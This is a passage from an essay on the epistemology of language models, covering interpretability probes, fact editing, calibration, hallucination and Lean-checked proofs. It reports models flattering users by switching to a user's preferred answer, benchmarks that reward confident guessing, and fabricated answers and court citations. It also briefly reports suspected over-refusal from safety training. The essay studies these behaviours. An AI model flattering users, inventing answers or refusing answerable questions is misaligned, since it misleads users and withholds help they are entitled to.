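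Yetman disagrees with Shea about success, though, and argues that a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if its user always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. If this is right, evidence that a model represents the garden's location isn't evidence that the representation explains any success. The explanatory test is right to include a separate question about each.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic used both kinds of evidence in 2024 to study one direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was the topic, so it didn't stand for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the direction's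 activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form was, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This extreme setting shows that the direction can control what the model writes, but the model might not rely on it to answer an ordinary question. Removing the direction and asking for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco would better test whether it does. Propositional knowledge also requires a representation that something is so, and this direction represents a bridge.

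### The Othello board

Othello-GPT, the model trained on Othello moves, comes from a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, the best-known experiment to combine probes with interventions. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs and takes ownership of them. A list of moves such as F5, D6, C3 shows where the players put their discs, but working out who now owns each square requires tracking every flip. The training lists contained no rules or pictures of a board.

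Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one per square, to read from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They also point out that a powerful enough probe might learn the rules of Othello during training, recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from them, even if the model had no representation of the board. This was a serious worry because the probes were small neural networks rather than linear formulas.

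Altering the activations to represent a different board made the model predict moves that were legal on that board. This largely answers the objection that the probes computed the board state themselves, because if they had, the alteration would not have changed the model's predictions in this way.

Later work explained why linear probes had done badly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a linear probe can recover the board state if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. This makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players, and the same disc can make a move legal for one player but not the other.

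Garg's floor supports this explanation. A predictor that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored all the flips, got 80% of the squares right, while the linear probe for black and white got only 74%. With "mine" and "yours", the probe got 99% against a floor of 81%, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The model's activations therefore contain the results of the flips in a simple format.

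Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on more models and games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven types of model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In some cases, all of them could match moves to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without any examples pairing the two. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies models trained on a mixture of Othello and variants of it. A direction found using one game worked nearly as well for altering the board in another as a direction found using that game itself. You would expect this if the state stands for the position on the board rather than a habit of continuing certain lists of moves.

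The model's representation of the board is also spread across several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares it to scratch paper that these layers write on and use. Changing it at one layer has some effect, but changing it at several works better. So a failed intervention at one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a state.

This is about as strong as the evidence gets that any model uses a representation. But the model's input includes every move, which is enough to determine the board. The question "Where is Koraku-en?" doesn't contain the information needed to answer it, so researchers also have to look for stored facts.

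### Locating a fact and editing it

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues that looked for stored facts in GPT-J, an early language model. They used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and record its activations as it predicts "Paris".
2. Corrupt the activations so that it no longer predicts "Paris".
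3. Restore the original activations a few at a time, and see which ones bring "Paris" back.

The activations that mattered most were in the middle layers' MLP modules, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues suggested that these modules work like a set of keys and values. The pattern for "Eiffel Tower" would be a key, and the module would output a value containing stored information about the tower, such as its location.

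They then tried to replace the value. In a simplified version of their method, the module is a table of weights W that turns the key k into the value v. To make it produce a new value v*, one changes the table to

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

The new table turns k into exactly v*. It has no effect on another key that doesn't overlap with k at all. If the other key has a tenth of k's overlap with itself, its value moves by a tenth of the same amount. So the edit should change what the model says about the Eiffel Tower and leave most other landmarks nearly alone, but it may affect ones whose keys are similar. (The published method also adjusts the change to disturb other keys as little as possible.)

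The edits mostly worked this way. After Meng and colleagues edited the model to place the tower in Berlin, it gave the new location for rewordings of the original prompt and said that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit usually left unrelated facts unchanged, though neither result was perfect. Changing one entry in the giant table of conversations would have changed only the reply stored there.

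But a year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the model worked about as well as editing where causal tracing had located the fact, so knowing where a fact seems to be stored doesn't tell you where to edit it.

One explanation, which Budding favours, is that the model stores the fact across several layers, with some redundancy. Another is that a successful edit may override a stored fact without changing it. If you put up a false sign at a station, you could send a tourist to the wrong city and change all her later decisions together, without altering her guidebook or learning how it was organised. Similarly, when a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower all change at once, the common cause may be something the researchers have just added.

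Causal tracing helps a little here, because it restores activations that the model produced by itself. Removing the supposed state would help more. If the model could then no longer answer any of the related questions but could still answer others, its answers to the related questions would have depended on a common state before anyone edited anything.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding argues that results like these are preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. In this sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when one internal cause produces many related performances. This is meant to require more than behaving as if one followed the rule, but the rule doesn't have to be written down somewhere to consult.

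Davies set three conditions, which Budding explains with a toy network that answers either "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about landmarks.

- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs have meanings. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city do I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" are about the same fact.
- Causal systematicity: the network's inner workings follow the same pattern. A single mechanism produces all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces those about the Brandenburg Gate.
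- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning share some physical property that makes them engage the same mechanism.

A network that had memorised the answer to each question separately, like the giant table, could give identical answers but would fail the condition of causal systematicity. Interventions can detect this, because changing one memorised answer doesn't change the others.

Davies himself thought that neural networks of this general type couldn't meet the condition of syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activation in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee don't all share a single property. Budding replies that they don't need to share an identical property. Language models give words with similar meanings similar patterns, and this similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to process those words.

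Similar patterns don't guarantee this, though. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" and "Koraku-en is not in Okayama" share nearly all their words, so a model might give them quite similar patterns even though they need opposite treatment. Support for Budding's claim comes instead from the evidence that edits carry over to rewordings, but that evidence has the weakness illustrated by the false sign at the station.

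Even if models meet Davies's conditions, they may not have propositional knowledge. After its edit, the model consistently places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. If a single mechanism now produces all these answers, the model meets the conditions as well as it did before, but it can't know that the tower is in Berlin, because the tower is in Paris. Tacit knowledge in this sense is closer to tacit belief, which may be true or false. Budding acknowledges that people dispute whether to call it knowledge, and sets aside whether it supports any stronger claim. Meeting the conditions is still some evidence that a system represents something, since we would expect such a system to have a single state behind many answers.

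### Four conditions for a belief-like state

A model can link a garden with a city without believing that the garden is there. It might activate the same link while writing a story or reporting someone else's mistake. So some researchers look for a state that marks statements as true or false, whatever their subject. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating such a state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

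- Accuracy: what researchers read from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent, and they stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and animals.
- Use: the model tends to use the state as one would use a belief in determining what to write.

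Researchers look inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on them. Economists can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if she picks correctly, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not be motivated by money.

A 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell shows why accuracy isn't enough. Their probes separated true statements from false ones well, but their data had no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing gives 50%), even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. So the probes met the accuracy condition on the original data but failed the coherence condition.

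The probes may have detected whether the words in a sentence usually occur together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" usually do, and adding "not" to the sentence doesn't change that. A probe that detected only this would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but it would also label "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

Coherence isn't enough either. Collin Burns and colleagues had built probes without any labels, mainly by requiring consistent readings for a statement and its negation. But "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent as "this is true", and a probe might find either. (This method also did badly when Herrmann and Levinstein reworded the sentences.)

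Whether a model uses a representation is the hardest condition to test. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But a true belief is useful to a liar as well as to an honest adviser, so researchers can't always predict what a model will do with one unless they know the model's aims.

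### Directions for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that models have a linear direction for truth that carries over from one set of statements to another. Garg's analysis supports part of this. Predictors that saw only the text got 97% to 99% right on statements comparing the size of two numbers, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained such predictors on the number statements and tested them on translations between Spanish and English, they got 49% right, while the published probes got 97%. The wording of the number statements therefore can't explain the probes' success on translations.

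How well a truth direction generalizes depends on the subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions learned from simple facts worked well on other questions about stored facts, worked much less well on most tasks that required counting facts, and failed on multi-step arithmetic. For at least one of the counting tasks, a new probe could separate true from false statements, so the model had the information, but in a different direction.

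Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the readings of such probes can also depend on related sentences earlier in the text. If the text has just said that workers have moved Koraku-en to Kyoto, a rational reader might change their mind about where it is. A model might do the same, or it might only track what is true according to the text, as a reader of fiction does. A probe that gives a single number can't distinguish the two.

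Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make the most thorough attempt to explain why truth directions sometimes carry over and sometimes don't. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and carried over well to the other four.

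They then asked the model science questions, and asked them again after adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie told to please the user. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies.

Part of this failure may come from the labels. A model that changes its answer after someone disagrees may be flattering them, or it may have been persuaded. If it was persuaded, it wasn't saying anything it represented as false, and a good probe should not have detected a lie. But persuasion doesn't explain the whole failure. A probe trained on these examples could detect the switches, so something in the activations distinguishes them.

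A probe trained on all kinds of examples at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain and others that do so in only one. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of both kinds of direction.

They then tested how pushing a smaller model along these directions affects its answers. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the model along directions that worked in only one domain raised the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

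The general direction is more uniform, but it seems to help the model least. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be just a sum of narrower directions, and that only the narrower ones affect the answers. If so, researchers could use the general direction to tell whether a statement is true even though the model never uses it. However, the effects were small in both cases, and the questions tested only factual recall.

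Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, with more encouraging results. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. The results were best for single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. This may partly explain why they differ from Ying and colleagues' results, since a direction that has no effect in a whole layer's activations might still matter in one component. Reliable changes in behaviour can also be small, and they don't necessarily improve the answers.

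### Recording what a system believes

David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious programme, which he calls propositional interpretability. He thinks researchers should explain AI systems as we explain people, by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting the window open. The goal would be "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes in a system.

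Each of the methods above supplies part of such a record. A truth probe gives something like the model's attitude to a proposition the researcher chooses, but it doesn't show which propositions the model is relying on at the moment. The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge shows what the model is processing, but directions for the bridge and for San Francisco could both be active in a model that took the bridge to be somewhere else. Editing comes closest to a whole proposition, since it changes where the model places a particular tower, but it deals with one fact at a time and doesn't show whether the model believes that fact or is only supposing it.

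A full log could help us show that the chatbot represents Koraku-en garden as being in Okayama, treats this as true, and uses it when choosing a train. We would also need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief that something is so. Philosophers haven't agreed on one, as the dispute between Yetman and Shea about success illustrates.

### World models and the explanatory test

A language model without a world model could have only what Paul calls instrumental knowledge. But some systems trained to predict the next token do seem to have world models, since Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) even concludes that Othello-GPT has systematic understanding of the game, as the paper defines it. This conclusion is generous, because the model was trained to predict legal moves, not to find good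 ones.

For ordinary language models, the case against Paul is weaker. The geographical information in Llama-2 has the structure of a map, but Garg's analysis doesn't test whether the model uses it. The edited facts affect what a model writes, but a link between one tower and one city is at most a very limited world model. The evidence would be stronger if moving Okayama on a model's internal map changed its estimates of the travel time from Osaka, Tokyo and Hiroshima to fit the new location.

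The answer probably differs from one subject to another. Beckmann and Queloz describe models that memorise their training examples for a long time, then switch quite suddenly to a compact method that also works on new cases. But they also find that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model. A chatbot could use a map for distances between large cities but rely on familiar phrases for small gardens. Paul could then be right about some of its answers and wrong about others.

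In the explanatory test, this evidence bears mainly on whether a system represents that p and whether it uses the representation. Probes help to answer the first question, and interventions help to answer both. To show that the representation also explains the system's *success*, researchers need to find that the system does worse when they damage the representation. The Othello experiments come close to showing this, because a model that follows an altered representation of the board will make moves that are illegal in the real game. Researchers have to establish for themselves whether p is true before they can label any examples.

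Grounding is harder to test. Suppose one model learned where Koraku-en is from people who had visited, and another learned it from the guidebook editor who was thinking of a different garden. The two models could end up with the same weights, and then every probe and intervention would give the same results. In Othello, researchers can change a move in the list and see whether the internal board changes with it, but for the garden they would have to trace the model's state back to the texts that produced it and find out how the people who wrote them knew.

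## Whether a model's true answers are justified

Suppose researchers have shown that a chatbot represents Koraku-en as being in Okayama and uses this representation when it books trains. The chatbot could still be right by luck. To rule that out, the researchers would have to find out how it acquired the representation.

A model's true answer about where the garden Koraku-en is might be justified by the chain of causes that runs from the garden, through the people who wrote about it, to the training text and the model's weights. Most people who know where Koraku-en is have never been there and learned it through a similar chain, from a book or a friend. Philosophers call this testimony, and few doubt that people can get knowledge from it.

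### Training text as testimony

Cappelen and Dever believe that chatbots know a great deal, but they think it is too simple to treat training text as testimony. A model in training doesn't understand English, so they doubt that the texts can tell it anything. They add that a model knows many things that no training text stated, and rejects many things that some texts did.

The point about English seems to hold only for the early part of training. If a finished model understands English, it probably began to understand it long before training ended, and it processed a lot of text after that. The mismatch in content isn't much of an obstacle either, since well-read people also draw their own conclusions and disbelieve some of what they read.

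A more serious difference is that people can weigh their sources. A traveller who reads in an atlas that a garden is in Okayama, and on a joke forum that it is on the moon, can work out which to trust. Pre-training, by contrast, rewards a model equally for correctly predicting the next word in either source.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose a garden is equally likely to be in Okayama or Kyoto, and each witness is right 80% of the time. If one witness names Okayama, it becomes four times as likely as Kyoto. If three witnesses each went to look and all name Okayama, it becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely. But if the second and third only repeated what the first told them, it is still four times as likely. People on the internet often copy one another, and a model that in effect counted every copy as a new witness would be far too confident in the claims they copied most.

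Models probably do better than that. Text from an atlas continues differently from text on a joke forum, so a model that predicts both well must distinguish them somehow. Developers also do some of the weighing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that models may repeat factual errors from their training text, but that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A pupil whose teachers chose good textbooks benefits from their judgement even if he couldn't judge a textbook himself. We usually grant that he knows what he learned from those books, although he has no way to notice when his teachers chose badly.

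For many facts, the chain also runs through very few texts. Kalai and colleagues consider facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has only been through pre-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things you have seen exactly once is a good estimate of how likely the next thing is to be new to you. A garden's name and history give some clues to its location, so the location is less arbitrary than a birthday, but a small garden may appear in very few texts.

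### Famous places and obscure ones

*PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies which found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make things up about it. This is a problem for reliabilism, which judges a belief by the track record of the process that produced it.

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about famous places and 40% of questions about obscure ones. Someone asks it which city an obscure garden is in, and it answers correctly. Is that answer justified?

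We need one more detail. Researchers ask the model 100 questions about obscure places, ten times each. On 30 of them it names the same city every time, and 26 of those answers are right. On the other 70 its answers vary, and the first answer is right only 14 times. The garden is one of the 30. The process that produced the answer then has at least five descriptions:

| Description of the process | Right answers |
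|---|---|
| Answering questions about places, when 90% are about famous ones | 89.5% |
| Answering questions about places, when half are about famous ones | 67.5% |
| Answering questions about obscure places | 40% |
| Answering questions about obscure places, when the answer never varies | 87% |
| Answering this question about this garden | 100% |

If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 80% of the time, the answer is justified under three of these descriptions and unjustified under two.

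Some of the descriptions are easier to reject than others. The last makes every consistent true answer justified, including a lucky guess that the model repeats. The first two make justification depend on what users ask. If a travel agency began sending the model questions about remote villages, and the share of questions about famous places fell below about 73%, the overall rate would drop below 80%. The answer about the garden would then stop being justified, even though the model had not changed.

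A reasonable rule is to describe the process using only differences that affect how the system arrives at its answers, such as how often a place appears in the training text, but not what other users ask. If the model is guessing when its answers vary and using something it has stored when they stay the same, that difference matters too, and its answer about the garden is justified despite its poor record on obscure places. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can also describe mechanisms in more or less detail, but it gives researchers something to look for inside the model.

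A model may not always answer even an easy question correctly, because it may pick its words partly at random. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. This standard is demanding, since a model that is right on 99% of attempts has only about a 37% chance of getting a question right a hundred times in a row.

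### Right for the wrong reason

Models can also be in Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true by luck. The garden Shuraku-en is in Tsuyama, a city in Okayama Prefecture. Suppose a model has confused it with the more famous Koraku-en and represents it as being in the city of Okayama. If a user asks which prefecture Shuraku-en is in, the model gives the right answer, Okayama Prefecture, but infers it from the wrong city.

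Suppose too that the model usually gets both kinds of step right, so that a reliabilist would count the answer as justified. But the answer is true only because Tsuyama happens to be in the same prefecture as the city the model represented instead. If the user asked for a train to the garden, the model would direct them to the wrong city. On the explanatory test, the representation isn't grounded, because the garden's real location doesn't explain it.

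The case is invented, but models sometimes reach an answer through an intermediate step like this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the corresponding representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers could look for a mistaken city in the same way, or ask the model which city the garden is in, but a test that grades only the final answer would miss the mistake.

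### Telling knowledge from guesses

A model's true answers would be easier to defend as justified if something inside the model distinguished answers it has good grounds for from guesses. Calibration is one sign of this. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.7, for example, about 70% of them are right.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training should make a model fairly well calibrated, at least in a basic sense. If the model consistently gave too much probability to some group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training keeps making such adjustments. They also reproduce OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

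A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, and whichever date it picks will almost certainly be wrong. The low probability is a sign that the model is guessing, so it could say "I don't know" instead. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

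They blame the way developers test models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p points on average, which is never worse than nothing. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average value of answering is then

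p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is right on 95% of questions about famous places gains 0.5 points on average by answering one. If it is right on 40% of questions about obscure places, it loses 5 points on average by answering one of those. To do well, it has to act on the difference.

Researchers at Anthropic found part of a mechanism that could do this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features (directions in the activations that stand for something) made the model decline to answer by default. Other features, which responded to familiar names, suppressed this group. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for the Batkin question,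 the model claimed that he played chess.

So the model did have internal states that helped to separate what it knew from what it didn't. But a familiar name is not the same as a known answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggested that it recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, and then had to guess. If it had happened to guess one of his papers, the answer would have been true and would have looked just like knowledge. (People make this mistake too. You can feel sure that you know an actor's name and then come out with the wrong one.)

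Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (May 2026) that confident falsehoods persist even in the most advanced models. But some tests have begun to change. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its overall index on how many factual questions a model gets right, and another 5% on whether it avoids making up answers.

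A model's hallucination rate measures how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and this rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, though only one other model got more of the factual questions right. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model had the lowest rate among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, a condition that excludes models that score well just by refusing almost every question. Gemini's low rate supports the point in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that models needn't hallucinate, because they can decline to answer.

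Suppose that both models get 50 out of 100 questions right. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives wrong answers to about 30 of the rest, so about 63% of its answers are right. The second, with a rate of 4.2%, gives about 2 wrong answers, so about 96% of its answers are right. Now suppose both say that Koraku-en is in Okayama, having learned it from the same texts. Only the second model is justified if the process that produced the answer is "answering factual questions", but both may be if it is "recalling something that many texts agree on". Either way, a user who sees only the answer has much better reason to trust the second model.

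Calibration doesn't help users unless the model expresses its uncertainty. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, users will take the 15 wrong answers as seriously as the 35 right ones. This has serious consequences in court, where, according to Voss, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

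### Reliable without reasons

Even a model that rarely guessed would not satisfy people who think knowledge requires reasons. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models have reliable information but lack what Hila calls reflective knowledge. Someone with reflective knowledge understands the basis on which a claim is true or, when they can't, keeps evaluating how reliable their sources are. In Hila's view, models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but they have no access to the reasons it is well founded and can't evaluate evidence for themselves.

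Cappelen and Dever reply that models have evidence. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk rock, it said yes, described the band's abrasive sound and lyrics, and named bands the group had inspired. These reasons could justify the model's belief only if the belief was based on them, and the model may have produced them only after settling on "yes". One could test this by changing what the model has been told about the band's sound and seeing whether its answer about punk changes too.

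Many facts don't come with reasons of this kind. If ChatGPT answers that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, Cappelen and Dever suggest that its evidence is its own disposition to continue the text that way. They compare this with a speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that some strings of words aren't English sentences, and their reaction is evidence because long exposure to English produced it. A model's training may give it something similar for facts about the world. Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have shown this, and they allow that the disposition may be evidence only in an extended sense.

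The comparison is imperfect because speakers' sense of what is grammatical helps determine what is grammatical, which makes it a good guide, whereas what people tend to write doesn't affect where a garden is. This kind of evidence is also too easy for a model to have. A model that guesses "Kyoto" is disposed to say "Kyoto", so it would have evidence for its guess too.

Their reply works better if the evidence is the strength of the disposition. A model that gives "Okayama" a probability of 0.98 across many wordings would then have stronger evidence than one that gives it 0.3 and happens to pick it. If the model is well calibrated, a strong disposition indicates that the answer is true. The model would still need to use this information, for example by checking a doubtful answer before booking a train. Hila could reply that the model doesn't understand why its strong dispositions are reliable,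 but most people don't understand why their memories are reliable either.

### Passing a claim through a tool

Hila's claim that models can't evaluate evidence is harder to defend now that models can search the web and query databases. But using a tool doesn't automatically improve a model's justification. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) criticizes common agent software for treating everything a tool returns as an observation, even when the tool is another language model. It compares the result to a Gettier case, because a claim comes to be treated as well supported for reasons unrelated to what makes it true.

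Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling tools by what they do. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, provides information about the world. A computation, such as sorting a list, derives something from existing observations. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims, which they would never allow a system to treat as observations. The chatbot gains support for its answer by looking up the garden in a railway company's list of stations and nearby sights. In their view, it gains none by querying a second language model prompted to act as a "Japan expert", however good that model is.

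This seems too strict. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten cities. If they agree, the probability that they are both right is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.004) ≈ 0.99

If the second model is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.8. A second source is a useful check only if it could reveal a mistake by the first. A human expert produces claims too, and asking one is often an excellent way to check something.

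The labels can also mislead in the other direction. A web search looks like an observation, but it may return a page that a language model wrote, such as LLMpedia's entry on Koraku-en. A chatbot that found this entry would seem to have independent confirmation that the garden is in Okayama, but the entry would only reflect what another model had learned from much the same texts.

### A proof that anyone can check

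In mathematics, a model can give its justification along with its answer. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

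Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had good reason to value the computer check. In 2019 two mathematicians had announced a proof of the same conjecture in a 19-page paper. Aaronson thought the paper looked approachable and clear (*The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*), but it turned out to contain a fallacy.

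People still have to check some things that Lean doesn't, above all whether the formal statement is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a formal statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but can't detect that the author meant something else.

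A mismatch between a paper and its formal proof can mislead readers even when the proof is sound. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A human reader can then be in something close to a Gettier case. If they believe the main theorem because "it was checked in Lean", they may well be right, but their reason doesn't support what they believe.

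The experts who worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof have the fullest justification, since they can see why the theorem is true. Aaronson's justification was good too, but it depended on trusting them and Lean. The justification of the system that found the proof is less clear. Nobody had proved the theorem before, so the system wasn't passing on something people had already justified, although its proof builds on earlier mathematicians' ideas. The finished proof doesn't show how the system reached the theorem. If it followed the steps it wrote down, it had the same reasons as a mathematician who does so. If it produced a great many attempts and kept the one that Lean accepted, its position was more like Aaronson's.

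Where the justification is stored also matters. Any grounds the chatbot has for "Okayama" lie in how training shaped its weights, while the grounds for the theorem are in a text. A new copy of the same model might be unable to reproduce the proof without that text, so it may be more accurate to attribute the justification to the whole system, including its records, than to the model alone.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, raises the question more sharply. OpenAI's release included a proof of it with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. Whether anyone knew at that point that the conjecture was true depends on what knowledge requires. If it requires a grasp of the reasons, either OpenAI's model knew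 or nobody did. If a reliable check is enough, people who had made sure that the formal statement matched the conjecture could know it was true without understanding the proof. But in that case, a chatbot's inability to explain why its memory is reliable doesn't by itself show that it doesn't know where Koraku-en is.

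## What tests of a model's knowledge measure

In most tests of what a model knows, researchers ask it questions and count the right answers. They rarely require the model to give reasons, and even more rarely look inside it. What a good score shows depends on how they chose the questions and what they count as knowledge.

### From filling blanks to listing facts

Petroni and others built LAMA, their 2019 fill-in-the-blank test, from a knowledge graph. This is a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as Germany and Berlin, related by "capital". Fierro and colleagues point out that a fact counted as known if the model filled in the blank correctly for just one wording.

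Most later tests use short questions instead. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the best models now score close to the maximum on many popular question sets. The answers are often online, so they may end up in the training text. A question set also covers only what its writers thought to ask. If the only question about Koraku-en is which city it is in, a model that knows nothing else about the garden gets full marks, while one that knows who built it and when, but not the city, gets none.

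Giordano and Razniewski therefore told models to list everything they knew about a subject, and compared the lists with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model's list covers. The overall score, F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

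The test covered 20 models in September and October 2026, though not the newest ones. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.45 (64% precision and 35% recall). The sources supported 93% of GPT-5 Nano's statements, but those statements covered only 9% of the facts.

Low recall doesn't have to mean ignorance. A resident of Okayama asked to write down everything she knew about Koraku-en would leave out a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31% when the researchers set it to reason more before answering, mainly because it then listed about twice as many facts. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training suppressed its answers.

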